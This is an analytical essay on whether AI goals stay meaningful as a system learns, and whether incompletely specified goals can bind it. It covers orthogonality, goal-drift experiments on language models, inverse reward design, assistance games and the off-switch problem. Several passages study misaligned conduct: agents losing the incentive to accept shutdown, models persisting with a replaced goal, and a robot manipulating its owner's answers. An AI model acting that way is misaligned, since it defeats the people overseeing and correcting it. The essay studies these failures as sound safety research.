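A commenter on Arbital replies that the problem arises only because the example leads people to write a goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter argues that the process that first taught an agent what a word referred to could teach it again under a new theory. That seems right for an agent that learned the word from examples. It doesn't help an agent whose programmers fixed the meaning by hand, and it assumes that the new theory still includes something the word can refer to.

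### Goals that turn out to be undefined

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of a goal that may refer to nothing. Programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal we state in terms of our present understanding, such as making human life more meaningful, might turn out to be undefined in this way.

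His example doesn't quite show that the goal is undefined. The AI has to understand what "soul" means to conclude that souls don't exist, just as critics of perpetual motion have to understand the idea they reject. Its goal still has a meaning, but every outcome scores zero. A better example would be an AI that learned that "soul" had never meant anything definite, so it couldn't give any outcome a score, even zero.

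The discovery also might not change what the AI does. If it still thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that souls exist, and it wants nothing else, it should go on filling churches. De Blanc's method might have the same effect. It would probably match a full church in the new model with a full church in the old one, where many of the people are on their way to heaven. The AI would then value full churches as much as before, although nothing could satisfy its original goal.

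Tegmark concludes that only goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined, and that none of these seems worth having. He says a truly well-defined goal would specify where every particle should be at the end of time, and it isn't clear that physics has an end of time. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that even physical goals aren't safe. For example, the definition of a metre mentions light, a vacuum and a second, and the meanings of these terms depend on scientific theories that might be wrong. The diamond agent example supports his view, since its programmers thought they were counting something purely physical.

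But a goal doesn't have to be as precise as Tegmark requires. An agent choosing between two possible factories needs to know which would make more paperclips, and it can work that out without having a preference about every particle in the universe. An imprecise goal causes trouble only when the agent has to choose between outcomes that the goal doesn't rank.

### Could a very capable agent keep a simple goal?

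Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary more or less independently. Arbital explains it by supposing that aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same task, so according to the weak form of the thesis, such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that wanting paperclips would not make the agent any more complicated or less capable than the difficulty of the task requires.

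The thesis doesn't cover goals that nobody could work towards, however much they were paid. Arbital's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. "As many paperclips as possible" is different because it can be achieved to a greater or lesser degree, even though the agent could never finish.

The thesis also leaves open what agents will want and whether they will keep the goals they start with. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One could accept this and still think that most intelligent agents would eventually stop wanting paperclips.

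Villarreal argues, in a semiotic critique, that learning must change such a goal. On his account, a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs, so any knowledge an agent can use in its plans alters the meaning of the sign for its goal. He imagines an agent that has learned to find yellow cheese in a video game and is then put in a maze where the cheese is white. A simple agent represents its goal as a certain colour and shape somewhere in the maze. A superintelligent agent might work out that it was in a game and plan to manipulate the game's makers into restoring the yellow cheese. Its representation of the goal would then include the makers and their software. Villarreal concludes that very intelligent agents can't have very simple goals.

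One commenter replies that, from a fixed viewpoint outside both agents, we can say the superintelligent agent has a richer conception of the same goal, which is still to get yellow cheese. The commenter admits that this requires some assumptions, because an agent's behaviour always fits more than one goal. The simple agent might want the cheese or only want to be near yellow pixels. Villarreal answers that the outside description only expresses the goal at one moment, in terms of our own associations.

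Villarreal's answer is too strong. If every new association gave an agent a new goal, a marathon runner would change her goal each time she learned about another hill on the course, and two runners who knew different things about Boston could never want to finish the same race. A goal must be able to survive learning in some sense, and an obvious one is that the same outcomes would still satisfy it. In this sense both agents have the same goal. Villarreal has shown that learning changes how an agent represents its goal, and often how the agent acts, but not that it changes what the goal refers to.

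The commenter's point that a goal need not pick out a single best state also applies to a paperclip maximizer as it learns. When it thinks of a possible world it had never considered, it only has to count the paperclips there and compare the total with those of other worlds. If its goal were one particular world, it might have to find a new favourite each time.

### Would it reconsider?

A very intelligent agent might understand its goal perfectly well and reject it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise this possibility against the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon say that these premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general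 intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill in finding means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. The frame problem concerns the general's ability. An AI whose goal is to win at Go would also need this ability to become dangerous. For example, it would have to consider things beyond the board to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can do this would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

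Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the AI could certainly consider the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, but might have no reason to accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the AI evaluates actions using "better" to mean only "leading to more wins at Go", then the claim about promises is false in its terms, and its intelligence will help it see that.

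Häggström treats the paperclip maximizer similarly. If it considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems, it needs a criterion for choosing between the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will usually find that keeping its present goal leads to more of them. He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offer to make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ if the maximizer adopts the ecosystem goal. The maximizer would then change its final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

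The comparison between the soldier and the general actually supports Häggström. The general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. She is revising an instrumental goal, and the example gives no reason to think she would revise her final one. Müller and Cannon reach that conclusion by relying on the fact that people sometimes reconsider their goals on ethical grounds.

Häggström's argument assumes that the agent has a stable final goal and judges everything by it, a gap he partly admits. If there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then be compelled to act on, no such agent is possible. Häggström doubts this, since it requires three disputed philosophical claims to all be true, but he doesn't rule it out. Even if he is right, he has shown only that an agent with such a goal would have a reason to keep it. An AI that training had left with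 many conflicting motives might reconsider them as people do.

Totschnig thinks that even an agent with a clear final goal could rationally change it. In one of his arguments, he follows the philosopher Steve Petersen in asking whether something that looks like a paperclip still counts as one when the agent has used up all the paper and people. If the agent decides that it doesn't, it will not turn the whole universe into paperclips. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can reply that the agent still has the goal of maximizing paperclips. Totschnig says this would be little comfort to people who hoped to control the agent, because they couldn't predict what it would take the goal to mean.

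Totschnig is right about control, but it doesn't follow that the agent has changed its goal. It may have found out what its goal required, like the collector who learns that a painting is by a pupil. His example of obsolete concepts is more difficult. Suppose somebody had ordered us long ago to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could interpret the order as that person understood it, in which case we can't carry it out, or as they would have understood it if they had known about oxygen. The wording of the order doesn't determine which interpretation is correct. Two agents could start with the same order, learn the same chemistry, and end up with goals that refer to different things.

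Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand what makes a goal worth pursuing. It would know that a goal gets its authority from a value the goal serves, and so would adopt only goals it considered valid. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it assumes that an agent that understands justification must also want its own goals to be justified. A paperclip maximizer could know everything about how people justify their goals and use that knowledge only to predict what they will do. If paperclips are its final goal, it does not want them for the sake of a further value.

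Tegmark points out that we use contraceptives even though we understand that evolution shaped us to pass on our genes, and he suggests that an AI might treat the goal we give it in the same way. But most people never had passing on their genes as a final goal. Evolution gave them desires for things such as sex and sweet food, which used to lead to more descendants. The example therefore shows that an agent can end up with different goals from the ones its training was meant to produce, but not that an agent with a final goal will abandon it on learning where it came from.

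### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models stick to assigned goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, to assign the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. No stock served both goals. The model then received news articles and emails that pressed it towards the other goal without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers call movement away from the assigned goal "goal drift". If a model put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal in a run without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

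All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Drift fell significantly when the prompt specified that this was their only goal and that they should ignore the other one. The researchers also found that models became more likely to continue patterns in their earlier text as that text grew longer, which may explain some of the drift. They make claims only about the models' behaviour, not about what happened inside them.

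Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models, mostly from 2025. All but the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

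In these runs, the versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related experiment, models had to return to maximizing profits after a period of minimizing emissions. Many bought profitable stocks with new money but failed to sell the fund's existing environmental stocks. Their behaviour departed from the goal, although they could apparently still represent it and knew which stocks would serve it.

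In other runs, a model may have understood the goal differently. GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably more when the prompt didn't say explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues say the model could have been genuinely uncertain about the goal, or could have read the prompt in a way that suited preferences it already had. The drift score doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only where the money went.

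An agent can also fail by keeping a goal after it has been replaced. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons first usually switched to the emissions goal.

None of these models had an ontological crisis, because "profits" and "emissions" meant the same at the end of a run as at the beginning. The pressure came from messages and the record of earlier choices. A closer test would change the model's understanding of the market halfway through. For example, the model might learn that the emissions figures combined two gases, only one of which was harmful. Researchers could then see whether it minimized the total or only the harmful gas.

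## Can a system be bound by a goal that was never fully specified?

The goal of minimizing emissions didn't specify which gases counted, and goals about more familiar things also have gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room, and one day a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) take this example from an earlier paper on AI safety and ask why a human porter would walk around the vase.

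The stated goal constrains the robot, since it keeps carrying boxes. It is harder to say whether the robot can also be constrained by what its owner wanted but didn't state. Human flourishing is a mostly unstated goal, and Laudan would have called it semantically utopian because its advocates can't describe it clearly.

### What a designer leaves out

To specify a goal completely, a designer would have to foresee every circumstance that could matter, which is the frame problem again, but for the designer rather than the robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give other reasons why rewards are incomplete. Working out more cases takes time and money, and there are some rewards that nobody yet knows how to build into a learning system. Designers also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even "get coffee" is two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the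 break room.

Specifying one more part of a goal can make the results worse. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this example in 1991 to argue that a fixed salary may work better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when leaving something out is harmful. In their main example, the designers of a website care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The site's value is the sum of the four scores, but people's attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with high diversity and well-being, and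 trades them away evenly:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true total rises at first and then falls below where it started, so anyone who checked on the system halfway would have thought it was a success.

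In this example the loss is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can be unlimited. Their theorem covers any objective that omits at least one thing the person values, if the robot maximizes that objective and two conditions hold. First, for any given level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, something the objective omits must be able to fall far enough.

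To see what the first condition does, let a be revenue and b well-being, with a + b ≤ 10, and reward only revenue. If the site's value is

U = 6√a + b,

then each further unit of revenue matters less than the last. Starting from a = 1 and b = 9, the value is 15. It reaches a maximum of 19 at a = 9, is back at 15 when a = 25, and at a = 100 it is −30. There is no lower limit unless well-being has one. But if the value is 2a + b, every exchange is worth making, and at a = 100 the value is 110. The designers forgot well-being in both cases, and in the second it did no harm.

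So an omission isn't always a disaster. But people usually care less about the hundredth unit of something than the first, and the theorem predicts trouble for preferences of that kind.

One remedy is to have the robot leave everything its objective omits unchanged, so that any gain in reward is also a gain in true value. But the robot would have to know what the objective omits, which is the original problem, and sometimes it should change those things. For example, if the robot is moving boxes of equipment for trauma patients, breaking a vase to deliver them is acceptable.

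The other remedy is for the designers to keep revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and is always rewarded for the things that currently matter most. In the website example, the designers would start rewarding diversity before it fell too far. They never have to write down everything they value at once, but they must recognise each part when it becomes important, and the robot must not stop them from revising the objective.

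### How contracts bind people to unwritten terms

Economists have long known that people can't write complete contracts either. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every possible state of the world. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay $200" doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom supply implied terms that both sides can roughly anticipate. A porter paid per box will still walk round a vase in her way. She knows that if she breaks it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court or her neighbours would say she should have been careful. She can also predict which duties nobody would read into the contract, such as finishing the job after her employer has locked her out.

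People can be bound by terms that nobody wrote for the occasion, which is a problem for the view that only a specified goal can constrain an agent. This doesn't fully answer that view, though, because the porter's society had dealt with many broken things and had its customs before she was hired. When a system does something that no custom covers, there may be no implied term to find. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that incomplete goals are especially risky in situations the designers never contemplated.

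Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of getting AI systems to do what people want will need outside norms of this kind. They think programming the norms in is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the vase is sacred, for instance, the trauma patients may themselves believe breaking it will hinder their recovery. The system would instead have to be able to consult the norms, as the porter does. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible input-output pair.

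A language model has read far more about vases, courts and manners than any porter, so it may well know the implied terms. But the porter also has reasons to act on them. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would still knock over the vase, even if it knew this would upset its owner.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The main proposal for giving a robot such a reason is to have it treat what its designer said as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt but never thinks of lava. If the robot encounters lava and interprets its reward literally, it may go straight across.

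Instead, the robot could ask which true goals would have led Alice to write that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she was more likely to choose a reward the better its results would have been, by her own standards, in the places she was thinking about. If w is what she really wants and r is the reward she wrote,

P(r | w) ∝ exp(β × average true value of behaviour under r in the training environment),

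where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. There was no lava in training. A goal that punishes lava and a goal that ignores it would therefore have served equally well there, and Alice's reward can't tell the robot which of them she has. Her silence about lava is no evidence that she doesn't care about it.

This is how people interpret each other. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. If Alice had been thinking about lava, her silence about it would also be informative.

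The robot still has to decide how to act under uncertainty. Suppose a short cut across the lava gains 5 points, and the robot thinks there is a 2% chance that crossing lava loses 100. The average gain is 5 − 2 = 3 points, so a robot that maximizes the average will take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route that does best under the worst reading of its goal that it considers plausible, which avoids the lava. In simulations, robots that reasoned like this entered lava less often than literal ones, even when the designer had built no lava detector. They did worse when they saw the terrain only through a classifier trained on familiar ground, which often mistook lava for something safe.

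A robot this cautious avoids anything its designer never mentioned, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold, so it would often do better to ask.

### An example in which the robot asks

An assistance game models a robot that can ask a person what they want. The person and the robot share a single reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and what the person wants. Only the person knows what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the model, points out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot what they want and gives the robot a reason to learn it.

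Suppose a woman tells her gardening robot to clear the bed by the wall. She may mean that it should dig up the plants (reading A), or she may want the plants and mean only the fallen leaves (reading B). Digging is worth 10 if A is right and −20 if B is right, and the robot gives A a probability of 0.7. If it digs at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

If it asks first, at a cost of 1, and digs only if she says A, the expected value is

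0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

So the robot asks her. It doesn't yet know which goal it has, but its uncertainty has already changed what it does. Her answer is relevant by the test used earlier because it could change which action is best, and the robot could work this out without knowing the answer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives a general formula for the value of asking. Before subtracting the cost of asking, this value is the smaller of the expected good and the expected harm the robot would do by acting. Here these are 7 and 6, so asking is worth 6 more than the best the robot could do alone, or 5 after the cost. The paper uses this result to explain why a robot might let a person switch it off. If she does so only when its plan is bad for her, the robot loses nothing it should want.

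This depends on her answers being good enough. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 13e. That is still 2.75 if she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she is wrong more than about 38% of the time, the robot does better to dig at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

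A defender of the original argument could say that the robot's final goal is fully specified, because the goal is to do what the woman wants, and that only the details are missing. That seems right, but it concedes most of the point, since "what she wants" leaves almost everything open and still rules out digging before asking.

### When the robot has the wrong list, or is too sure

The woman may mean neither A nor B. Perhaps her dog is buried there and she wants nobody to touch the soil. If the robot gives this reading zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, and zero times any number is zero. If she then shouts "Stop!", the robot has to explain the shout some other way, for example as a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases like this, in which programmers' errors in the set of possible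 rewards remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a similar limit on inverse reward design, which can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward.

The robot also needs a correct theory of how people's behaviour reveals what they want. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that even mild errors in this theory can lead to wrong conclusions about the goal, and describes an error-free theory as unlikely ever to be found.

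Even a robot with the right list will stop asking once it is confident enough. If p is the probability it assigns to reading A, digging at once is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 10p − 1, so it stops asking when p passes 0.95. This is sensible if it is right 19 times out of 20 at that level of confidence. But a robot that is 96% confident on evidence that supports only 70% will dig up the bed, for an expected value of 1, when asking would have given it 6.

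A robot that starts out too sure may leave the person no way to correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks, taking turns. The person wants shape X, and the robot expects shape Y. At this stage, somebody building X alone would have to put the next block at the side, while somebody building Y could put it at the side or on top. If b is the robot's starting probability for X and she puts her block at the side, its new probability is

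b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot still expects Y and puts the last block on top, which completes Y. If she starts with the top instead, the robot puts the last block at the side, which also completes Y. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get X, whatever she does.

The robot wrongly assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have it assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted Y could have made that clear by building upwards, so when she places a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants X. They prove that for a certain class of these games, one round of such reasoning is enough to identify the goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Outside that class, the best strategy is usually too hard to compute, and other researchers have worried that a robot that reads messages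 into people's actions will make mistakes when they aren't sending any.

The robot could reserve some probability for readings nobody thought of. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.95 and gives 0.05 to an unknown reading under which digging would be worth −100. Digging at once is then worth 4.5 and asking is worth 8.5, so it asks. This would have saved the dog's grave. But the robot needs some way of guessing how bad the unknown could be, and if it always assumed the worst, it would never stop asking. Carey suggests making obedience to shutdown commands depend on less, for instance on one small part of the program that engineers have verified, so that it survives mistakes everywhere else. I think this is the better protection, though Carey describes difficulties with the simple ways of doing it, and it means that deference no longer follows from the goal.

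*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a further problem, which arises when a robot tries to maximize the sum of several people's payoffs. Each person may gain by exaggerating, so what they tell the robot is less reliable evidence of what they want. "What people want" is then hard to learn, and its meaning may be unclear until someone decides how to add their wishes together.

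### A goal that nobody has worked out

In 2004 Yudkowsky took this idea much further by proposing a goal for a powerful AI that he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, and it should act only where those wishes agree. Nobody has carried out this extrapolation, and perhaps nobody could. The goal describes a procedure, and the AI should do whatever the procedure would output.

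A result can guide an agent before anyone has calculated it. Suppose I promise to give a friend £100 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit, but the promise is definite, and she could reasonably sell it for about £10. Similarly, an AI could be confident that better-informed people would not want a famine but have no idea what they would think about opera. It could then work to prevent famines without interfering with opera.

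Unlike the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, though, the extrapolation may have more than one result. Someone who learned economics before ethics might end up with different wishes from someone who learned them in the other order, and "if we knew more" doesn't specify which order to use. Whoever adds that detail to the procedure will be making some of the choices that the procedure was meant to make for us.

Even so, the goal would have some content. It ranks one outcome above another if every acceptable way of filling in the procedure does, but not if they disagree. A goal with gaps can therefore bind an agent in some choices and leave it free in others. For example, "plant something edible" rules out daffodils but doesn't decide between beans and peas. How much the goal of human flourishing rules out depends on how much its acceptable versions have in common. I suspect it rules out quite a lot, since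 hardly anyone's version allows mass starvation, but probably much less than its advocates hope.

### What a pointer is connected to

"Whatever she wants" and "whatever we would want if we knew more" are pointers, which pick out a goal by its relation to something else. They have the same form as "the theory of quantum gravity" or "whatever my owner means by 'blick'". They use ordinary words and mention people who exist, so they are better connected to the world than perpetual motion is. The gardening robot can learn about its owner's wishes from what she says and does, because her wishes help cause her words and actions.

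But the robot's goal must be connected, through her answers, to what she wants. Suppose its goal were only to hear "A" and then dig. It could talk her into saying "A" every time, and would count each conversation as worth 9. The true average would be zero, because it would dig up plants she wanted three times in ten, and asking the question also lowers the total. The robot would be manipulating her answers, just as the agent that holds a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera manipulates what the camera records.

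*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problem from the point of view of a very intelligent successor that has to respect the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology". If the woman's wishes are inconsistent, or she believes in something that doesn't exist, the successor has to decide what her wishes amount to, which may cause an ontological crisis about somebody else's goal. No amount of contact with her will settle this by itself. The successor can learn from contact which person the pointer is about, and a good deal about what she would say. But if two interpretations fit everything she would ever say or do, either there is no fact about which is right or the successor can't find it out.

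### Petersen's argument

Steve Petersen thinks that a system which has to work out its own final goal is likely to arrive at an ethical one. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from the gaps in "maximize paperclips", which leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation. Nobody could settle all of this ahead of time, so the agent would have to learn the rest.

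Learning a final goal seems impossible, however. If the agent revises the goal for a reason, it seems to have a deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers it with specificationism, the view that practical reasoning includes making vague ends more specific. Scrooge, for example, comes to prefer warmth to money. Saying that he always wanted happiness doesn't help much, since the question was what happiness would be. Petersen proposes that the standard for specifying an end is coherence among everything the agent believes and wants. This standard rules out some answers, but he thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself.

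The assistance game is another solution. The gardening robot's final goal is always to do what the woman wants, and it learns what she wants as it might learn anything else about her. Petersen could object that giving the robot this goal is as empty as telling Scrooge to be happy. But the woman's answers give the robot evidence of what she wants, and Petersen has to explain where the paperclip agent would get evidence about its own goal.

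He suggests that it gets some from its makers. An agent plans for its future selves and copies to carry on its goals. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, the line between a later self and a descendant is blurred, so it should see itself as carrying on the goals of those who came before, including the people who built it. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together. Those people also belong to a wider group with overlapping goals, and finding a coherent goal among all of them looks like ethical reasoning.

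The step from successors to predecessors is the weakest in Petersen's argument. An agent wants its successors to share its goals because that helps achieve them. It has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, which may conflict with its own. Coherence doesn't supply one, because an agent could coherently decide that C-clamps count as paperclips and that its makers' opinion doesn't matter. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

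Petersen puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at only about 30%, and he grants that one with a simple goal that needed no learning could still be very dangerous. His argument is stronger as a reply to the claim that a goal must be complete before it can guide anything, because an agent can use the part of the goal it has to decide how to investigate the rest. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, go further and argue that goals can take shape gradually as an agent interacts with its surroundings, so there need not be a finished goal for it to discover.

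### Do language models ask?

The gardening robot asks because someone gave it the probabilities. Language models constantly get instructions with gaps, and they have to notice a gap before they can ask about it.

In 2025 Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested whether models can identify missing information with *QuestBench*, a set of reasoning problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model has to choose from a list the question that would make the problem solvable. The best models did very well on school mathematics with a missing number, but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often failed even when they could solve the complete version, so identifying what information is missing seems to be partly a separate skill from working out how to reach a goal.

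Guessing also works fairly often. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, another 2025 paper, Chenyang Yang and colleagues found that models met 41.1% of the requirements that developers had left out of their prompts. But prompts with gaps were about twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Adding requirements didn't reliably help, because the models had trouble following so many at once. So a complete specification wouldn't solve the problem even if somebody could write one.

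Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing still can't judge whether a question is worth asking.

Developers now publish long statements of how their models should behave, and these have gaps too. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models in conversation to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The gardening robot makes the same comparison, but with numbers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, relies more on judgment than on rules. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording, the reasons offered for it and what Claude understands of the company's intentions. This is much as a court interprets a contract, and it is close to Petersen's idea of coherence. Anthropic also declines to define words such as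 "good" and "ethical" and says it means whatever they ordinarily mean, so these words are pointers.

The constitution treats human oversight differently from other matters. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining it, even if Claude has no doubts about its own judgment. In an assistance game, by contrast, an agent defers less as its doubts fade. The instruction has a similar purpose to Carey's small verified module, but nobody can verify it in the same way because a model has to interpret its words. A model might still have to decide, in a case nobody at Anthropic had imagined, whether an action would count as undermining oversight.
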